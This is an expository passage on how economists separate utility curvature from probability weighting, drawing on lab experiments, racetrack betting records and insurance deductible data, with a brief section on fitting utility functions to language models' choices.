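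In another experiment, Wakker and Deneffe asked 54 people to choose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live, depending on which of two diseases they had. They kept 41 sets of answers. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If we give 6 years a utility of 0 and the last answer a utility of 1, the first answer has a utility of 0.25. They then asked 20 of the participants what chance of living for the last number of years, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as the first number for certain. This is the best-or-worst method from the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and it should also have given 0.25. The average answer was 0.535.

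The trade-off method gave similar utility curvature for money and years of life, although participants were more cautious about years of life in their other answers. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution to departures from expected utility rather than to a more concave utility curve.

The money and the operations were imaginary. Each answer also sets up the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The method requires the participant to weight the event the same way in every question. Its advantage over a joint fit is that it doesn't depend on a formula for either function.

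### Different people, different formulas

Even a good estimate for the median person may describe few individuals. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) analysed choices over many real gains and losses in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that participants belong to a small number of types and estimates both each type's behaviour and the probability that each participant belongs to each type.

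Participants in all three data sets fell into two main types. About 80% weighted probabilities clearly non-linearly, broadly as prospect theory describes. The other 20% weighted them almost linearly and behaved much like people who maximise their average payoff. The model assigned nearly everyone to one of the two types with a probability close to 1. A single curve fitted to everybody's answers would make the second group look risk-averse when its members are close to risk-neutral.

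The same problem arises when researchers infer the shape of the utility function from how people respond to larger stakes. People often become more cautious as the sums grow. *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) argues that interpreting this change requires allowing for probability weighting and different types of people. It attributes the extra caution about large gains mainly to changes in how most people weight probabilities.

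Small experiments also limit how many theories researchers can compare. In *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues released a data set of over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 decision problems. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues then used machine learning to search for better theories in an experiment they describe as the largest on risky choice up to that time.

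Each theory was written as a neural network with restricted connections. The network for expected utility can learn a utility curve of almost any shape, but it has to multiply each utility by the stated probability. The network for prospect theory can also learn the weights that replace the stated probabilities. Comparing the two networks therefore tests the structure of each theory rather than a particular choice of formula.

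The search rediscovered several historical improvements on expected value, but the group's new model was more accurate than existing theories. It contains more than one utility function and more than one weighting function, and mixes them according to the gambles on offer. If people choose this way, the curvature an experimenter measures depends partly on which gambles she includes.

### Riskless tasks that produce the same curves

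A fitted utility curve might not reflect a preference at all. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one version, the participant would receive the contents of one box picked at random, so 90 boxes with $25 and 10 empty ones gave a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror", the participant would receive the average of all the boxes. The same set was then worth exactly $22.50, so any other valuation was a mistake.

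The main experiment had 184 online participants, who each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. They made much the same errors in both, overvaluing sets with few full boxes and undervaluing sets with many. Oprea estimates that the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and that apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. Participants who deviated more in one version also tended to deviate more in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the usual pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

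Suppose someone values the 90-box mirror at $19. A researcher who mistook it for a lottery and assumed undistorted probabilities would fit a utility function of about x^0.38. Because the mirror involves no risk, that curve would describe how the person handles a tedious calculation.

Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result. Among 113 university students with five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions. The pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

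Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake in the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuations of the mirrors were about right, while those of the lotteries followed prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. About 3% of participants in earlier experiments did so.

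Simonsohn also explains how confusion could look like probability weighting. Someone who picks values at random between $0 and $25 will answer $12.50 on average. That is too much for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and too little for a 90% chance. Random answers therefore overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, just as probability weighting does.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through them. Even among participants who made no errors on these questions, average valuations of mirrors departed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries, and errors in valuing mirrors still predicted errors in valuing lotteries. Oprea considers the median misleading because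 it happens to fall among the correct answers, while the errors are heavily skewed in one direction.

The lean is weaker evidence than it looks, because random answers on a bounded list would produce the same lean. But this objection also applies to lottery experiments. Simonsohn and Oprea agree that researchers have paid too little attention to how errors can look like risk preferences, though Simonsohn thinks the problem was much smaller in the older studies.

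Direct choices avoid this bias, because random answers to a choice between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25 would split evenly. The results conflict. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries. Simonsohn describes a 2025 experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. But only about half of Wu's participants took the 10% lottery, so the preference for unlikely gains was weaker than prospect theory suggests.

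In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he rejected prospect theory, which was always meant to describe behaviour. The dispute is about whether that behaviour reflects what people want. The answer matters to an adviser who uses a client's measured utility curve to choose a pension, because the client may not want the adviser to copy her mistakes.

Complexity can also change how concave a utility curve appears. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) report that people undervalue options they find complex, in tasks that include visual perception and compound gambles. They argue that risk aversion and mistaken beliefs can't account for this under expected utility. If people find a gamble harder to assess than a sure sum, some of their apparent risk aversion may be caution about their own judgment. The trade-off method may not avoid this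 problem, since it requires people to compare two gambles.

### When gains compound

Peters's theory that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth predicts that the same person's utility curvature will differ between circumstances. Meder and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, with fewer than 20 participants over two days. Abstract images added or subtracted fixed sums from a participant's money on one day and multiplied it on the other. Participants learned each image's effect by watching their balance change, then chose between gambles that each had two equally likely images as outcomes.

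Meder and colleagues fitted power utility functions separately for each day. The curves were close to linear when gains and losses added up and closer to logarithmic when they compounded, as the theory predicts. An agent with one power utility function for wealth should have had the same exponent on both days.

However, the experiment doesn't show that participants were maximising growth. A utility function outside the power family can have different relative risk aversion at different levels of wealth, and compounding changes which levels a person can reach. Participants may also have remembered roughly how strong each image was and added up the strengths. An image that doubles wealth and one that halves it would seem to cancel out, and the person would appear to have logarithmic utility even if they weren't thinking about the long run. The small sample makes it harder to tell these explanations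 apart.

### Language models

Researchers have begun to fit utility functions to the choices of language models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) repeatedly made language models choose between two outcomes described in words, and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. It then fitted utilities to lotteries over these outcomes and compared them with the probability-weighted averages of the outcomes' utilities. The match was closer in larger language models. For goods that come in different quantities, a logarithmic curve fitted well. The utilities remained strongly correlated when the questions were reworded or translated, or the options were relabeled. The forced choices are a limitation, because a language model with no preference between two outcomes still has to pick one.

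*Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (2025) found less stability. It fitted prospect theory to models' answers to economists' questionnaires, then replaced the numerical probabilities with words that typically express similar probabilities, such as "maybe". The theory didn't describe the models' choices reliably, especially when the wording of the uncertainty varied. The two results are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still handle uncertain language erratically. But anyone who measures a model's utility curvature with numerical lotteries would need to check it again before using it to predict choices described in words.

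## Insurance and racetrack betting records

Economists have used records of racetrack bets and insurance purchases to ask whether attitudes to risk come from a curved utility function or from weighted probabilities. Bettors and insurance customers risk their own money, whereas participants in laboratory gambles usually play with the experimenter's money and sometimes with no real money at all.

### The favourite–longshot bias

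American racetracks pool the bets on a race, keep a share and divide the rest among the people who backed the winner. The odds therefore depend on how much people have bet on each horse. At odds of 4/1, a winning $1 bet makes a profit of $4.

If bettors knew each horse's chances and cared only about their average payoff, bets at all odds would lose the same percentage on average. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, examined all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and backing horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) similarly reports that a $1 bet returns 85 cents on average at 1/1 and 63 cents at 30/1. This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias, a longshot being a horse unlikely to win.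 It also appears in Britain and Australia, though studies of Hong Kong races didn't find it.

Suppose bets at exactly 100/1 lose 61% on average. A winning $1 bet returns $101 including the stake, so these horses must win about once in 259 races. One explanation is that bettors know this and have convex utility. If losing the bet has utility 0 and not betting has utility 1, winning $100 must have a utility of 259 to make the bet acceptable. With linear utility it would be 101. The other explanation is that utility is linear, but bettors treat a 1 in 259 chance as if it were 1 in 101.

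Records of bets on a single winner can't separate the two explanations, because each probability comes with only one prize. The same was true for the students who valued different chances of winning $100.

### The compound-bet test

Snowberg and Wolfers distinguished between the explanations by using bets on several horses at once. An exacta is a bet on the first two horses in order, a quinella on the first two in either order, and a trifecta on the first three in order. They estimated a utility curve and a weighting function from the win bets, then used each to predict the prices of the other bets.

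With convex utility and correct beliefs, only the overall chance of winning matters, so an exacta should give as poor a return as a longshot with the same chance. For the weighting model, Snowberg and Wolfers assumed that bettors separately weight the chance that the first horse wins and the chance that the second horse beats the rest, then multiply the results. An unlikely exacta may combine two moderate chances, neither of which bettors distort much.

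For example, suppose bettors treat a 4/1 horse as having a 1 in 5 chance of winning and a 9/1 horse as having a 1 in 10 chance. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse's chance of coming second is 0.1/0.8, or 1 in 8. The exacta then has a 1 in 40 chance, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. In the reverse order, the chance is 1/10 × 0.2/0.9, or 1 in 45, which corresponds to 44/1. The average odds in the data were the same, 39/1 and 44/1.

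The table shows how far each model's predicted prices were from the actual ones, on average, as a percentage of the actual price.

| Bet | Number of bets | Error with convex utility | Error with weighted probabilities | Share of bets where weighting was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

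Weighting did better for all three kinds of bet, but its errors were still large, and neither model explained the prices well at long odds. The calculation for second place assumes that the remaining horses keep their relative chances, which may be wrong if, for example, a beaten favourite was injured. When Snowberg and Wolfers used the observed frequencies of second-place finishes instead, the errors for exactas were 33.7% and 24.4%.

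They also compared exacta and quinella odds to estimate which of the first two horses had won. Across 60,288 races, the weighting model's estimates correlated positively with the results, while the convex model's correlated negatively. The convex model assumes that a 39/1 exacta has as low an expected return as a 39/1 horse, so it underestimates the exacta's chance of winning. Since the records give odds only for the exacta that won, the model tended to underestimate the chances of whichever horse had come first.

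The evidence supports probability weighting over convex utility only if the theory has bettors weight each stage of a compound bet separately. If they weighted the bet's overall chance of winning instead, weighting with linear utility would predict the same prices as convex utility, because both models were fitted to the same win bets. The evidence therefore counts as much against Yaari's theory, if bettors apply it to that overall chance, as it does against convex utility.

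### What a lower deductible costs

Insurance customers also choose how much risk to keep when they choose a deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. A lower deductible means a higher premium. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) found that 83% of the 50,000 homeowners in his data chose a deductible below the highest available, even though the extra premium was well above what the lower deductible saved them on average.

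Explaining these choices by the curvature of the utility function alone would require a coefficient of relative risk aversion in the hundreds. Even with a coefficient of 100, an agent would refuse a 50-50 bet that risked 1% of its wealth, no matter how much it could win. Rabin's theorem predicts this absurd result for people who are cautious about small risks.

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) used a large American insurer's data on 4,170 households that first bought both car and home insurance from the company in the same year, 2005 or 2006. The data included every premium each household was offered and the deductibles it chose for car collisions, other damage to the car, and the home. The researchers used a larger data set of over 400,000 households to estimate each household's chance of making a claim, based on its characteristics and claims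 history.

In the table, the average saving is the average chance of a claim multiplied by the reduction in the deductible. These figures are rough because premiums and risks differ between households.

| Cover | Chance of a claim in a year | $1,000 to $500: extra premium | $1,000 to $500: average saving | $500 to $250: extra premium | $500 to $250: average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, collision | 6.9% | $41 | $34.50 | $54 | $17.25 |
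| Car, other damage | 2.1% | $23 | $10.50 | $30 | $5.25 |
| Home | 8.4% | $74 | $42.00 | $56 | $21.00 |

On their home insurance, 82% of households chose a deductible of $500 or less, and 31% chose $250 or less. Paying more for a lower deductible than it saves on average isn't irrational in itself, but the sums at risk were small for people who owned a house.

### Estimating curvature and weights together

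Barseghyan and colleagues valued each policy as

(1 − Ω) × u(w − p) + Ω × u(w − p − d)

where w is wealth, p the premium, d the deductible and Ω the weight that the household gives to the chance of a claim. Under expected utility with correct beliefs, Ω equals that chance.

A choice between two deductibles can't determine both the curvature of a household's utility and the weight it gives to the chance of a claim. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay at most $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may have linear utility and treat the 5% as 10%, or it may weight the chance correctly and have an absolute risk aversion of 0.00222. In the first case, it would pay another $25 to cut the deductible from $500 to $250. In the second, it would pay only $18.61, because under concave utility each additional dollar of loss lowers utility by more than the one before.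 Data on choices among three or more deductibles can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

Barseghyan and colleagues first estimated absolute risk aversion by assuming that households don't distort probabilities, and got 0.0129. When they estimated risk aversion and probability distortion together, the estimate of risk aversion fell to 0.00064, with households weighting chances of 2%, 5% and 10% as if they were about 8%, 11% and 16%. The next table shows how much a household would pay, according to these estimates, to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500 if a policy with the higher deductible costs $200.

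| Chance of a claim | Average saving | Curvature only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $42 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $56 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | $131 | $78 | $104 |

The model with curvature alone predicts that households respond more strongly to differences in risk than they actually do. A model with weights alone fits significantly better, though the statistical tests support including both.

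If we treat 0.0129 as the coefficient of an exponential utility function, the household would refuse an even chance of losing $54 or gaining any sum. With 0.00064, the loss would be about $1,080, which is still hard to believe. But the estimate of curvature is sensitive to the assumptions. Allowing for unexplained differences between households raises it to about 0.0015, while using power utility and assuming average wealth of $33,000 lowers it to around 0.00001. The estimated weights stay much the same under all these assumptions.

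Barseghyan and colleagues also tested two theories in which feelings about results distort the weights. In Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, people give extra weight to results below a gamble's certainty equivalent. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory of loss aversion, people feel losses relative to what they expected. If we set both theories to give a 2% chance a weight of 8%, Gul's gives a 10% chance a weight of 32% and Kőszegi and Rabin's gives it 38%, both at least twice the estimate. Neither theory alone can explain the choices, although either could play a part alongside probability weighting.

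The distinction between utility curvature and probability weights matters for predictions. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, consider households with a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Suppose one household has exponential utility and would pay $1,500 for full insurance. If it weights the chance correctly, it would pay about $1,337 for a policy with a $2,500 deductible. If it treats the chance as 10%, it would pay about $1,224. To forecast demand, a regulator who wanted to require such deductibles would need to know which explanation is right.

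### Comparison with the laboratory

The weighting formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices about losses gives a 2% chance a weight of 6%, a 5% chance a weight of 11%, and a 10% chance a weight of 17%. These weights are close to the insurance estimates, even though the students' gambles were imaginary. But as the chance approaches zero, the formula's weight does too, while the insurance weights level off at about 7%. Barseghyan and colleagues say the function they estimated looks more like the one Kahneman and Tversky first proposed in 1979, though the insurance records include little data on chances below 1%.

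Racetrack bettors distort probabilities in the same direction as laboratory subjects, but by much less. The formula that fits their win bets gives a 1% chance a weight of about 1.6%, compared with 5.5% under Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains. A 50% chance gets a weight of 49% at the track and 42% in the laboratory. Track odds combine everyone's bets, so well-informed bettors may offset some of other people's mistakes.

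The evidence on the shape of the utility function is less consistent. Tversky and Kahneman's curve is slightly convex for losses, which would make people less willing to pay for a low deductible, while the main estimates from insurance data are concave. The strong loss aversion they found in students doesn't explain low deductibles either, because every possible result of buying insurance is a loss relative to the customer's starting wealth.

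Some early racetrack studies seemed to support loss aversion. They found that people bet more on moderate longshots in the last race of the day, perhaps to win back their losses. But Snowberg and Wolfers found no statistically significant difference in the last race in their much larger data set.

Choices are noisy in both settings. When Barseghyan and colleagues simulated deductible choices with and without their model's random errors, the simulated choices matched only about half the time.

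### Beliefs, menus and sellers

Insurance and racetrack betting records don't show what people believed. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households knew their chance of a claim. A driver who wrongly thinks she has an 8% chance of a claim would choose the same deductible as one who knows it is 2% but weights it as 8%. Telling the first driver the true figure could change her choice, but the second already knows it.

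Insurance menus also cover a narrow range of risks. Nearly all the estimated chances of a claim were below 16%, so the records can't show whether households underweight large probabilities, as people do in experiments. Deductibles of $250, $500 and $1,000 account for 97.5% of the home-insurance choices. Customers may accept whatever an insurance agent suggests, and an agent paid by commission has a reason to suggest more cover.

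Cash shortages can also make people look more or less risk-averse than they are. In *Mental Accounting, Access Motives, and Overinsurance*, Fels (2015) argues that people who divide their money into separate budgets may insure because they fear that one budget won't cover a repair. In *Liquidity Constraints and the Value of Insurance*, Ericson and Sydnor (2026) study households that can't easily borrow. Such a household may pay a lot to avoid a sudden $1,000 bill but may also refuse extra cover at a fair price if the whole premium is due at once. An economist who ignored the cash shortage could infer concave utility in the first case and convex utility in the second.

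Bettors may pay for entertainment. A person with linear utility and accurate beliefs wouldn't make bets that lose 23% on average unless she enjoyed making them. If the thrill of winning grows with the odds, it has the same effect on prices as convex utility, so the compound-bet test is also evidence against that explanation. But the test treats all bettors as one typical person, and it can't rule out that people enjoy some kinds of bet more than others.

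*Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* uses data on 4,859 policyholders affected by the Marshall Fire, which burned through suburbs near Denver in December 2021, to examine households insured for less than the cost of rebuilding. Under a concave utility function, such large losses are the most important to insure, and overweighting small chances would make full cover even more attractive. People who pay extra to avoid a $500 loss but leave part of their house uninsured fit neither account well. They may have overlooked the coverage limit.

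A single measure of curvature may also miss relevant features of the utility function. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured prudence and temperance in an experiment with 658 adolescents. Prudence means preferring to bear an unavoidable risk when one is better off, and temperance means preferring not to combine independent risks. Both were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive behaviour and financial decisions, and omitting them could give misleading results about risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues rule out prudence in their main estimates by approximating utility with a quadratic function, whose second derivative is constant.
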